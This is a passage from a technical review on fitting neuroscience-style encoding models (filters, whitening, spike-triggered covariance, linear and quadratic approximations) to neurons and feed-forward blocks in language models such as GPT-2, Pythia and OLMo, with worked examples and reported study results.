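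Whitening matters a great deal here because word frequencies vary so widely. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of a text and raises a neuron's activation by 0.2 above average, while "oboe" makes up 0.001% and raises it by 5. The response-weighted average multiplies each increase by the word's frequency, giving 0.01 for "the" and 0.00005 for "oboe". The unwhitened filter would give "the" 200 times the weight of "oboe", although "oboe" has 25 times the effect on the neuron's activation.

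### What is easier than in a brain, and what is harder

According to *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, one advantage of artificial networks is that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like, without laboratory work. A language model also has no trial-to-trial noise, so researchers need to present each passage only once.

Software can also compute gradients, which show how the activation changes with a tiny change in each input. For an LN unit the gradient is

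∇r = f′(k·s) k

so it points along the filter, or directly against it, wherever it is not zero. One nonzero gradient is enough to recover the filter's direction, regardless of how the inputs are distributed. If the gradients at two inputs are not parallel, no LN model with a single filter can describe the unit exactly. A neuroscientist has to estimate this from many noisy responses.

Researchers can also intervene on an input direction, as they can on a single neuron. *Mind the Spike* (2026) studies models that process both images and text, in which one entry of the residual stream sometimes reaches an extreme value at a single token. It searches for the input direction that makes a block write most strongly to that entry and removes that direction while the model runs. This suppressed the extreme values, with only small changes in task scores in nine of ten models. Removing a random direction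 did not change how often the extreme values occurred on unaltered images.

Choosing inputs for a language model is hard mainly because words are discrete. An experimenter studying the retina can make a pixel 1% brighter, but no text lies 1% of the way from "guitar" to "piano". The gradient with respect to an embedding describes the effect of such small changes, and it may badly predict the effect of replacing one word with another, which is a much larger change. When Singh, Hsu and colleagues used gradients to search for text that activates a unit with a known preference, they identified the preference only about a tenth of the time.

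Word frequencies are also extremely skewed. Under Zipf's law, a common approximation, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the 100 most common would then make up about 45% of the text, while the token at rank 50,000 would occur fewer than twice per million tokens. The entry for the most common token would have about 46,000 times the variance of the entry for the rare one, so whitening would greatly amplify the noise in the rare token's weight.

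### Natural text, random tokens, word swaps or Gaussian activations

Natural text resembles what the model processes in use, so a filter that predicts well on it describes behaviour that matters. But the words in natural text are correlated in ways that bias the least-squares estimate, as in the "Manhattan" example.

Drawing a random token for every position removes the correlations between tokens. The least-squares weight of a token is then its average effect across random contexts. With enough data, a token that has no effect on the component gets a weight of zero, even if the component is not an LN unit. But random sequences contain almost no language. If all tokens are equally likely, "New" is followed by "York" about once in 2.5 billion positions, so a neuron that activates only on that phrase will appear inactive.

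Word swaps change one word at a time in natural text. The resulting change in activation is the causal effect of the swap in that passage, so an effect of "York" isn't attributed to "Manhattan" just because the two words often appear together. One rerun of the model is enough to measure the change in every component, but trying five alternatives at each of 64 positions takes 320 reruns per passage. The result also depends on the replacement. Replacing "guitar" with "piano" may hardly change a music neuron's activation, while replacing it with "ladder" may reduce the activation to zero.

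The researcher can bypass text by replacing the vector that a component reads with random Gaussian draws that have the same mean and covariance as the real vectors. The theorems for Gaussian inputs then hold exactly. For a plain neuron this only recovers w, but the method also applies to gated neurons and whole feed-forward blocks. Sampling may be unnecessary, because *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives formulas for the best linear and quadratic approximations to feed-forward networks, with or without gating. For a network trained on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs. The paper suggests transformers as future work. Real stream vectors have structure that a Gaussian distribution lacks, so the same approximation could be much less accurate on text.

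White-noise analysis has had partial success in image networks. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) fed a million noise images to a convolutional network that classified MNIST digits with 99.2% accuracy. They then averaged the images that the network assigned to each digit, which is spike-triggered averaging with the network's classification in place of a spike. To test how informative the ten averages were, they matched each real test digit to the average with which it had the largest dot product. This identified the correct digit 25.8% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Averages of real digits scored 63.1% on the same test.

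On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the noise averages reached 23.7% accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, even noise with some image-like structure barely helped. The averages from the best of seven networks reached 0.18%, against 0.1% by chance. That network assigned none of the million noise patterns to 564 of the classes. Random tokens could fail on language models in the same way, because specialized components might never respond to them.

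The method worked much better for single units. Borji and Lin report that the filters they obtained from noise were the same as the networks' own weights. The theory predicts this for a first-layer unit, which is an LN function of its input pixels. In the CIFAR-10 network, they first had to replace the rectifier with a smooth S-shaped curve because some rectified units gave no usable filter. They left spike-triggered covariance to future work.

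No one appears to have published a systematic application of spike-triggered averaging, spike-triggered covariance or neuroscience-style GLMs to a language model's components. Keller and Eisenmann's examples of methods that interpretability shares with neuroscience are linear probes and representational similarity analysis, which compares the response patterns of whole populations. The most systematic description of individual neurons, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, covers every neuron in GPT-2 but uses explanations written by GPT-4, not fitted filters.

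### How far back the inputs should reach

A filter over 64 positions is adequate only if words before those positions have little effect. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, measured the effect of earlier words in the smallest GPT-2. They took 600-word sequences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts, and replaced single words with one of the five alternatives to which another language model assigned the highest probability in that context. A unit's integration window is the average absolute change in its activation at each distance Δ from the swapped word, divided by the change at distance zero.

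The best of the curves they tried was a mixture of a power law and an exponential:

θ(Δ) = c(Δ + 1)⁻ᵃ + (1 − c)e^(−bΔ)

The exponential part falls off quickly in early layers. Its median rate b was 4.39 in layer 2, so it drops to about 1% of its peak after one step. By layer 6 the median was 0.70, so it halves with each step. The power law, which has a much longer tail, became more important with depth. Its median share c rose from 0.11 in layer 1 to 0.27 in layer 11, and its exponent a fell from 1.02 in layer 3 to 0.51 in layer 12.

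With c = 0.27 and a = 0.51, a word 63 positions back still has about 3% of the effect of the current word. These small effects add up over many words. Over 600 positions, more than two-thirds of the power law's total comes from outside a 64-position window. A short filter may therefore be adequate for a component in an early layer but miss much of the input to one in a late layer. An untrained network integrated evenly across its input, so the decay is a result of training.

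An integration window resembles the profile p(j) in the separated filter, but it doesn't show which words matter or whether they raise or lower the activation. Averaging the signed changes separately for each word would give a filter from the same experiment. Some sparse features may need only a few positions. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) finds that sparse autoencoder features organize around the most common short sequences of tokens, and it predicts which tokens will activate a given feature.

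A word's effect can depend on sentence boundaries as well as distance. Skrill and Norman-Haignere also swapped words in sequences of five 12-word sentences with all punctuation and capital letters removed. In later layers, the effect of a swap dropped when a sentence boundary lay between the swapped word and the recorded position. A fixed filter cannot represent this, because the weight of a word ten positions back would have to depend on whether a new sentence had started since.

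Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, examined the predictions of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 instead of their internal units. They gave the models a 100-word passage, left the last 1 to 20 words intact, and removed, shuffled or randomly replaced the rest. The damage to next-word prediction decreased as a power law as the intact part got longer, with an extra, sharp drop once that part included the whole current sentence. This extra drop almost disappeared when they deleted the last punctuation mark.

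The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the earlier one, where boundaries mattered without any punctuation. Late units could respond to a boundary without much effect on the next word. Either way, a researcher fitting a filter should include the position of the last sentence boundary among the inputs, or at least test the filter separately before and after a boundary.

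### Statistics that change along a text

Neuroscientists usually choose noise whose statistics stay the same throughout a recording. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model's activations lack this property. The paper compares two models' activations on samples from a large text collection with an artificial signal whose statistics are constant. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations at each position grew steadily along the text, but stayed nearly the same for the artificial signal. The correlation between activations a fixed distance apart also depended on their position in the text.

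A fixed filter may not fit a unit throughout a text, because the least-squares weights can change with position even when the unit does not. Suppose a unit is active when both "New" and "York" have appeared so far, and the two words appear independently. The least-squares weight of "New" equals the probability that "York" has appeared, because "New" has no effect without it. If each word has appeared with probability 0.1 near the start of the text and 0.5 much later, the weight rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

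If the researcher pools equal numbers of early and late positions, both words get a weight of 0.36, which is wrong for both parts. More text of the same kind will not correct this. Comparing early with late positions therefore tests a fit just as comparing news articles with code does. If the filters differ, the researcher can fit each part separately or add products of inputs, but both options require more weights.

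Lubana and colleagues also found that activations at the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current activation. Neighbouring positions are therefore far from independent, and a million tokens of continuous text contain much less information for estimating a filter than a million tokens from separate passages would. The training objective of standard sparse autoencoders treats each position independently. The paper's alternative splits each activation into a part that is predictable from the context and a new part. An encoding model could use this split to separate a component's response to the slowly changing topic from its response to the current word.

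### Regression on named properties

The clearest example of a filter over named properties comes from work on image networks. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) first showed why a description of a neuron should cover more than its strongest responses. Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn and measured the effect on the network's performance for every test image. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect, and the top 2% of images accounted for 10%.

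Their method describes a neuron's activation on an image as a weighted sum of the probabilities that certain concepts are present, such as "dog" or "snow". It works in three steps:

1. A model trained on images and captions estimates these probabilities for thousands of concepts in each image.
2. A regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights selects promising concepts.
3. A search adds the concepts one at a time, refitting the weights by least squares, and stops after ten or when another one no longer helps enough.

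One neuron responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Methods that use only the images with the highest activations missed the response to dog-like animals.

A second image-and-caption model then estimated the concepts in new images, so that the explanation could not benefit from the first model's mistakes. Across five networks, the average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.22 to 0.50. For ResNet-50 it was 0.38, twice that of the best earlier method but still only about 14% of the variance. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the real activations with the predictions in the running network, the average score was 0.07, on a scale where always using the neuron's mean gives 0 and a perfect prediction gives 1. They suspect that many neurons have no simple explanation, although errors in the concept estimates must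 also lower the score.

The same regression would work for a language model if someone scored passages instead of images. For a single numerical property, the researcher can plot the response against that property directly, as neuroscientists do with tuning curves. *The Other Mind* (2025) recorded how feed-forward neurons responded to the years 1525 to 2524 and selected those that responded much more strongly to a number presented as a year than to the same number on its own. It then compared the average response of the top 1,000 with a logarithmic function of the distance from 2025. Averaging can hide what the individual neurons do, because a thousand neurons that each switch on at a different distance could together produce a smooth logarithmic curve.

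*Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to propose the property a unit responds to. The method feeds every three-word sequence in a body of text to the unit and picks 30 at random from the 50 with the highest responses. A language model summarizes these in five candidate descriptions. For each candidate, it writes ten sentences that fit the description and ten that do not. The method keeps the candidate with the largest difference in the unit's average response between the two sets.

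The method was tested on 54 artificial units with known preferences, such as text about sports. It recovered 88% of the preferences, compared with 75% without the test on new sentences. When the three-word sequences came from an unrelated body of text, it recovered only 67%. The method was also applied to 1,500 learned features in each of 13 layers of BERT, an older language model. Related sentences raised a feature's response by 1.77 standard deviations on average, with smaller increases in deeper layers.

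These scores show that a description picks out text that activates the unit, but they don't measure how strongly the unit responds to a given passage. Singh and colleagues point out that the method describes only the largest responses and assumes that a short phrase can capture them. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) applies a similar test to descriptions derived from a neuron's weights. It splits the weights into several groups of related tokens, such as words for time or negation, and checks whether 40 sentences generated for each group activate the neuron more than 40 neutral ones. This can reveal several kinds of input that activate one neuron, but it doesn't predict the size of the neuron's response to ordinary text either.

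Neuroscientists have also begun to describe in words what activates a cell and what suppresses it. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used a deep network fitted to recordings from monkey visual cortex to find the 15 images that should activate each cell most and the 15 that should activate it least. A language model described both sets, and an image generator made new pictures from the descriptions. In visual area V4, the fitted network predicted that the pictures meant to activate a cell would drive 96.1% of the 205 cells above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, and that those meant to suppress it would drive 97.6% below the 5th percentile. In the earlier area V1, suppression succeeded for only 56% of cells, perhaps because fine patterns of light and dark are hard to describe in words. The test covers only extreme responses, so a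 description could pass it and still predict the responses to most natural images badly.

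## Neurons and feed-forward blocks

Only one layer of attention lies between the text and a neuron in GPT-2's first feed-forward block, so Gibson can calculate a filter over words for such neurons from the model's weights. The filter is a product p(j)c(v), where c(v) is the strength of word v and p(j) is a profile over distance j that all words share. Apart from the weights, the calculation needs only a single "calibration text" to set six constants.

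### A filter over words from the weights

An attention weight depends on both the word at a position and the position itself. Because GPT-2 adds its word and position vectors together, each attention score would be a word term plus a position term if the model did not rescale the stream first. Gibson approximates the rescaling in a way that keeps the two terms separate. The exponential in the softmax then turns their sum into a product:

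A(i) ≈ pos(i) · content(xᵢ) / D

D = Σⱼ pos(j) · content(xⱼ)

Here pos(i) is the weight the head gives position i regardless of the word there, scaled so that the weights add up to 1, and content(xᵢ) is a factor that depends on the word at that position. On web pages, the approximation typically puts about 5% of a head's total attention on the wrong positions.

The denominator D depends on every word in the context, which prevents the head from acting as a fixed filter. But D is a weighted average of the content factors, so it varies little when the average covers many words. If a head spreads its preference evenly over 500 positions and the words are independent, the standard deviation of D is about 4% of that of a single content factor. With only two positions, it is 71%. Gibson therefore uses six heads whose preferences decline slowly with distance, and fixes each head's D at its value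 in the calibration text.

Gibson also fixes the current token as "the", places it in the middle of the context window and gives all six heads the same position profile. For a neuron with weight vector w, the strength of word v is then

c(v) = Σₕ [contentₕ(v) / Dₕ] · w·(Oₕ Vₕ x(v))

apart from the rescaling, where x(v) is the vector for the word and the sum runs over the six heads. The last factor is the amount that word v would add to the neuron's weighted sum if head h put all its attention on it.

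Neuron 704 responds to Commonwealth English. It has its largest positive strengths for tokens such as "favour", "Labour" and "BBC", and its largest negative ones for tokens such as "color", "mom" and "Texas". The neuron was inactive on the calibration text, so averaging its responses to that text could not have revealed the filter.

To test the filters, Gibson ran the model on 1,000 web texts, put "the" at each position in turn, and recorded what the six heads added to each neuron's weighted sum. Across the selected neurons, the median correlation with the predicted contribution was 0.95, and the median share of unexplained variance was 0.14. A correlation of 0.95 would leave only 10% unexplained if the predictions were rescaled for each neuron, so part of the error is probably in their size rather than their pattern. The fit is good, but it covers only part of the neuron's input, because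 the current word and the layer's other heads also affect the activation.

The filter becomes inaccurate when the denominators change. Three of the six heads give extra weight to stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), so their denominators depend on how often these words occur. The filter consistently underestimated the context's contribution to a neuron for religious text in the Bible, where stop words are unusually distributed. Program code also produces unusual denominators. The problem resembles gain control in a sensory cell. Gibson suggests choosing a calibration text from the domain of interest.

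The method is harder to extend to models with rotary position encoding, such as Pythia. A rotary head could weight one word more than another at some positions and less at others, so a single strength per word might not describe it. Deeper layers are also harder, because earlier blocks have already changed their heads' input vectors.

### What averaging recovers from a gated neuron

In the gated neurons of Llama and OLMo, the nonlinear function is SiLU:

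a = SiLU(g·x) · (u·x)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z))

SiLU, also called Swish, is close to z for large positive z and close to 0 for very negative z. In between, it falls to a minimum of about −0.28.

Suppose the input x is standard Gaussian and the weight vectors g and u are orthogonal and have length 1. Then the weighted sums p = g·x and q = u·x are independent standard Gaussian variables. The table shows four equally likely inputs that differ only in the signs of p and q.

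| p | q | SiLU(p) | Activation a | a·p | a·q | a·p·q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 3.52 | 1.76 | 3.52 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.76 | −1.76 | −3.52 | 1.76 | 3.52 |
| −2 | 1 | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0.48 | −0.24 | 0.48 |
| −2 | −1 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.48 | −0.24 | 0.48 |
| Mean | | 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 2.00 |

The response-weighted average has a component along g equal to the mean of a·p, which cancels to zero, because every input has a partner with the same p and the opposite activation. Its component along u is the mean of a·q, which does not cancel. Over all Gaussian inputs,

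E[a x] = E[p SiLU(p)] E[q] g + E[SiLU(p)] E[q²] u ≈ 0.21 u

since E[q] is 0, E[q²] is 1 and the mean of SiLU(p) is about 0.21. The average therefore finds u and misses the gate completely, however much data the researcher collects.

The last column of the table does not cancel, so a second-order method can find the gate. The counterpart of spike-triggered covariance for graded responses is the matrix

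M = E[a (x xᵀ − I)] = ½ (g uᵀ + u gᵀ)

The factor ½ is the mean of p·SiLU(p), which equals p²/(1 + exp(−p)). The values of this product at p and −p add up to p², so its mean is half the mean of p². M maps g + u to ½(g + u) and g − u to −½(g − u), so it has eigenvalues of +0.5 and −0.5 along these two directions and zero along all others.

The eigenvectors are mixtures of the two filters, but the researcher can separate the filters here. The sum and difference of the unit-length eigenvectors point along g and u, in an order that depends on the eigenvectors' arbitrary signs. The response-weighted average points along u, which identifies the gate filter and determines the gate's sign.

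The best linear fit, 0.21(u·x), explains 12% of the activation's variance. An LN model with the filter g + u and the best possible curve explains about 48%. Adding the product 0.5(g·x)(u·x) to the linear fit raises its share from 12% to 82%, and higher-order terms account for the rest.

Real inputs are not centred like this. If u·x has a mean of m instead of 0, the response-weighted average of the centred input becomes 0.5m g + 0.21u. With m = −1, the weight on the gate is −0.5, more than twice the size of the weight on u. The filter fitted to a gated neuron can therefore change greatly from one kind of text to another.

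The inputs can be far from centred. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) examines a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector raises the probability of the token "again" and whose two input vectors both point roughly away from "again". Because the input vectors are so similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected the two weighted sums, g·x and u·x, to usually have the same sign. On a sample of about 20 million tokens, however, g·x was positive and u·x negative in 67.7% of cases.

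The tool GLUScope shows the strongest examples separately for each of the four sign combinations. For this neuron, a pattern related to "again" appeared only when both sums were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time. In the strongest of these cases, "again" was often the correct next token, or at least a plausible one, as after "once". Two negative factors give a positive activation, so the neuron makes "again" more likely. These activations tend to be small because SiLU never falls below −0.28, so an ordinary list of top examples would be filled with larger activations from the case where both sums are positive, which had no obvious pattern.

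An encoding model can handle this by predicting g·x and u·x separately and multiplying the results. Each sum is linear in the neuron's immediate input, so it is easier to predict than their product when the encoding model's inputs are words or earlier features. The researcher can also see whether a poor prediction comes from the gate or the other sum.

### Approximating a whole block with a polynomial

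A feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, whose output vectors it adds together. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* calculates the best linear approximation to such a block for Gaussian inputs without any fitting. A plain block computes W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where each row of W₁ holds one neuron's weights and each column of W₂ its output vector. Stein's lemma gives the covariance of each neuron's activation with the inputs, and the weights of the best linear map reduce to

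W = W₂ D W₁

where D is a diagonal matrix that contains each neuron's average slope. For a rectified neuron, the average slope is the share of inputs on which it is active. A neuron that is active on 10% of inputs therefore enters the linear map at a tenth of its full strength on every input. The real neuron contributes at full strength on some inputs and nothing on the others, and the linear map misses this switching.

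For a quadratic approximation, the paper adds every product of two inputs to the regression. It reduces the required averages to integrals over a single variable, which are easy to calculate numerically. The size of the result is a bigger problem, because a block with 768 inputs has 295,296 distinct products, each with its own weight for every output.

The paper's test network for MNIST digits had one hidden layer of rectified neurons. The paper modeled the images as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, one for each digit class, with that class's mean and covariance. The exact quadratic solution for this mixture required too much computation, so the paper started from the solution for standard Gaussian inputs and adjusted it by gradient descent. The resulting quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance when tested on samples from the mixture, which people find hard to tell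 from real digits.

The linear approximation's unexplained variance began to rise sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps and kept rising until about 4,000, while the quadratic approximation's error stayed nearly constant. The network had apparently begun to rely on products of pixels.

The linear part still mattered at the end. The linear map for ten digits depends on at most ten directions in the image. Removing four of these directions from every image lowered the network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten lowered it to close to chance, although people could still read the digits. A linear approximation can therefore find directions that a network depends on, even when it describes the network incompletely.

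MNIST is a favourable case because a simple mixture approximates its images well. For a language model, fitting the linear map to vectors recorded on real text is safer.

### How linear are the blocks of a language model?

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, measured how well a linear map predicts a feed-forward block's outputs from its inputs in three small models, GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m. Each model has 12 blocks with 768 inputs and 768 outputs. Whipp recorded each block's inputs and outputs on about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and fitted the map by least squares to 80% of them. The block's linear recoverability is the map's R² on the remaining 20%.

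| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Within GPT-2, the scores range from 0.22 to 0.996, and they do not rise or fall steadily with depth. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same size and the same activation function (GELU, a smooth relative of the rectifier), yet block 1 scores 0.95 in one and 0.45 in the other. Size and activation function are therefore not enough to predict the score. Whipp concludes that training, not architecture, determines how linear a block is. But the two models also differ in position encoding, and Pythia computes attention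 and the feed-forward block in parallel, so architecture could still be part of the explanation.

**One output can dominate the score.** R² for a whole block sums squared errors over all 768 outputs, so outputs with a large variance count most. If a block has two outputs with variances of 99 and 1, and the linear map predicts the first perfectly and the second not at all, R² is 0.99. Similarly, GPT-2's block 2 has an R² of 0.996, but the median R² of its individual outputs is only 0.16. A linear map of rank 1, which reads one direction and writes one direction, reaches 90% of the full map's score. Pythia's block 0 has a lower R² of 0.92, but the median for its outputs is 0.89, and a map needs rank 376 to reach 90% of the full map's score. The Pythia block is linear throughout, while the GPT-2 block has one very large linear output and hundreds of outputs that are mostly nonlinear.

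**A block's linearity score can depend more on the fitting method than on the block.** The linear map that Whipp fitted to GPT-2's block 1 by gradient descent scored 0.25 after 3,000 steps, while exact least squares scored 0.95 on the same block. The inputs are ill-conditioned, with about 30 million times as much variance in one direction as in another. Gradient descent needs small steps to stay stable along the direction with the largest variance, and steps that small hardly change the weights along the other directions. The fit would have needed about 50,000 steps, and stopping at 3,000 made one of GPT-2's most linear blocks look strongly nonlinear.

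Exact least squares removes this error but not errors from limited data. Each output has 769 weights, fitted to about 12,000 neighbouring, and therefore similar, tokens. GPT-2's block 10 scored 0.67 in the survey, 0.74 with twice as many tokens, and 0.43 on average in a five-part cross-validation. Most blocks varied much less, by 0.024 on average between the parts of the cross-validation, so the differences between blocks are more reliable than any one block's exact score.

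A shortage of data may also explain part of Whipp's result for TinyLlama, a larger model with 1.1 billion parameters and gated neurons. The linear maps for two of its blocks explained only 4–7% of the variance, and the median R² of individual outputs was negative. With unlimited data from the same distribution, least squares cannot do worse than predicting the mean, so the negative scores are a sign of overfitting or of a difference between the fitting text and the held-out text, in addition to any nonlinearity. Whipp treats this result as only a rough indication.

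The scores were similar on other kinds of text. When Whipp repeated the fits on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, the scores for each model's blocks correlated with those for Wikipedia at 0.95 or higher, and the average change was between 0.03 and 0.07. But Whipp fitted a new linear map for each text, so a block could get similar scores on two texts even if its maps differed. A stricter test would fit the map on Wikipedia and score it on *Moby-Dick*.

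### Is the rest a matter of products?

Quadratic terms added little to the linear fit of the typical block, although the gated neuron in the worked example was 82% quadratic and only 12% linear. Whipp kept the best linear map fixed and added 16 products of two weighted sums, each with its own output vector. Neurons in llama-160m also multiply two weighted sums, so these terms seemed especially likely to help there. The added terms raised R² by less than 0.01 in the median block and by 0.13 at most. Across the 36 blocks, the gain did not correlate with the variance that the linear map left unexplained. Whipp interprets the remaining variance as higher-order or distributed computation.

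The result does not rule out products, because the probe had only 16 and each block of Llama-160m has 3,072 neurons. If each neuron contributed one independent product and all contributed equally, the best 16 would account for only about 0.5% of the quadratic part. One would then expect a gain below 0.01 even if the block consisted only of products. Whipp notes that a probe with more products might recover more. The polynomial method avoids this limit because it includes all products at once, but its Gaussian assumption could be wrong on real text.

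Whipp also fitted small networks with a hidden layer and about a quarter as many parameters as GPT-2's original block. For llama-160m's block 1, this raised R² from 0.40 to 0.48. Replacing the small network's linear layers with layers that included products made almost no further difference. Most of the nonlinear part of this block seems to need many neurons, whatever their form.

### What the model loses when a block becomes linear

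When a linear map replaces a block, a close fit can harm the model's predictions more than a poor one. The usual measure of this harm is the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When Whipp replaced block 0 of llama-160m with its linear map, perplexity rose from 41 to about 117, although R² was 0.96. The same replacement in GPT-2, where R² was only 0.79, raised perplexity from 64 to 67. The 4% of variance that the linear map missed in llama-160m evidently contained something that later layers depended on.

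Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, measured how much performance drops when a linear map replaces a feed-forward block in larger models as well. He fitted each block's linear map to 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, with a small ridge penalty, and replaced one block at a time.

| Model | Blocks tested | Cheapest block | Most expensive block |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | +1.6% | +12.3% |
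| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | +0.38% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | +1.9% | +513.2% |

The percentages are increases in perplexity. The block omitted for GPT-2 Medium is the first, which Balogh describes as catastrophic to replace. In GPT-2 Large, by contrast, replacing any one block raises perplexity by at most 3.7%. The increases are generally larger in Pythia, and the block with the largest increase differs from model to model.

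Both studies test Pythia-160M. For block 2, Balogh reports a perplexity increase of 117.9%, or about 53 points, close to Whipp's 56. For block 0, Balogh reports an increase of 16.9%, or about 8 points, while Whipp reports 52 points. The ridge penalty or the choice of text might explain the difference. Whatever the cause, a single replacement score for an early block is not very dependable.

Replacing a block with a linear map can raise perplexity only a little even when the block is far from linear. The block adds its output to the residual stream, so if that output is small compared with the stream, even a large relative error changes little. In TinyLlama, where the linear map explained almost none of the variance, replacing a block raised perplexity by only 3 to 5 points from a base of about 20. Balogh's title therefore refers to nonlinearity that hardly affects the model's predictions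 on average, while linear recoverability describes the function that the block computes.

The average also hides large differences between tokens. Balogh measured how much the linear map increased the loss at each position in GPT-2 Medium. In layer 12, the median increase was 0.003, but at one position in twenty it exceeded 0.45. He then trained a logistic classifier to choose between the linear map and the full block at each position. It sent 25–56% of positions to the linear map while increasing perplexity by less than 1%. The classifier predicted individual cases only slightly better than chance, but it worked because the linear map barely increased the loss at most positions.

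Whether a position needs the full block depends little on its token. Balogh listed 221 tokens for which the linear map of layer 12 did worse than the full block on average. On other Wikipedia articles, the average gap for a token had almost no correlation (0.04) with its gap in the original text, and more than a quarter of the listed tokens that appeared there did better with the linear map. He concludes that the need for nonlinearity is contextual. The evidence that the token does not determine this need is strong, but there is weaker evidence that the classifier can predict it from context. In the last layer, a classifier given only the context scored 0.605 and one given only the token scored 0.567, while guessing would score 0.5.

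Balogh also permanently replaced four middle blocks of GPT-2 Medium with linear maps and trained the rest of the model further. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell by 10.2%, which he takes as a sign that the nonlinearity in these blocks was harmful. But training the unmodified model further lowered perplexity by 14.8%, so the improvement came from the additional training. A version that mixed the linear maps with the original blocks did better than this control, lowering perplexity by 17.3%. The model with linear blocks became much worse at predicting fiction.

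For someone fitting an encoding model, a nearly linear block is convenient because a filter can pass through it. Suppose a later neuron with weight vector w reads the stream after the block has added its output, and W is the block's linear map. Ignoring attention and rescaling, the neuron's weighted sum is

w·(x + Wx) = (w + Wᵀw)·x

so w + Wᵀw is its filter on the block's input. The block's overall R² is the wrong score for deciding whether this is accurate enough. The neuron reads only one direction of the output, and the researcher should compute R² for that direction. In GPT-2's block 2, where one output dominates, the two scores could be very different.

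### Do positive and negative activations need separate models?

Several studies from 2026 argue that individual neurons are better units of description than researchers had thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so its positive and negative activations have opposite effects on the model, and a description of the neuron has to account for both.

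In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each sign a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which has gated neurons, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the new estimates depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the auditor considers. Including weak activations mostly adds related topics. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

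Shone and Dunlap (2026) find in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its activations are negative whenever the gate is open, so "John" corresponds to the opposite of its output vector. A method that recorded only large positive activations would miss what this neuron does.

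This neuron has a single output but responds to two unrelated kinds of input, hacking tools and the Bible. An encoding model predicts when the neuron responds, so it needs weights for both. Evidence that neurons have simple outputs therefore doesn't guarantee that short filters will predict their activations.

A single LN model whose curve only rises can produce both positive and negative activations if the curve crosses zero, but it cannot represent a context that suppresses both. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 in passages about chess and −2 in recipes, but 0 in either if the passage is in French. "French" would need a negative weight to lower the chess response to 0 and a positive weight to raise the recipe response to 0, but a single filter gives it only one weight.

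Two rectified LN models, one for each sign, solve the problem:

a = max(0, k₊·s) − max(0, k₋·s)

"French" can now have a negative weight in both k₊ and k₋. A gated model also works, with a gate that closes for French and a second filter that is positive for chess and negative for recipes. The gated form needs only one weight for the suppression and matches how the neuron computes its activation. Since a closed gate weakens activations of both signs, this kind of suppression should be common in gated neurons.

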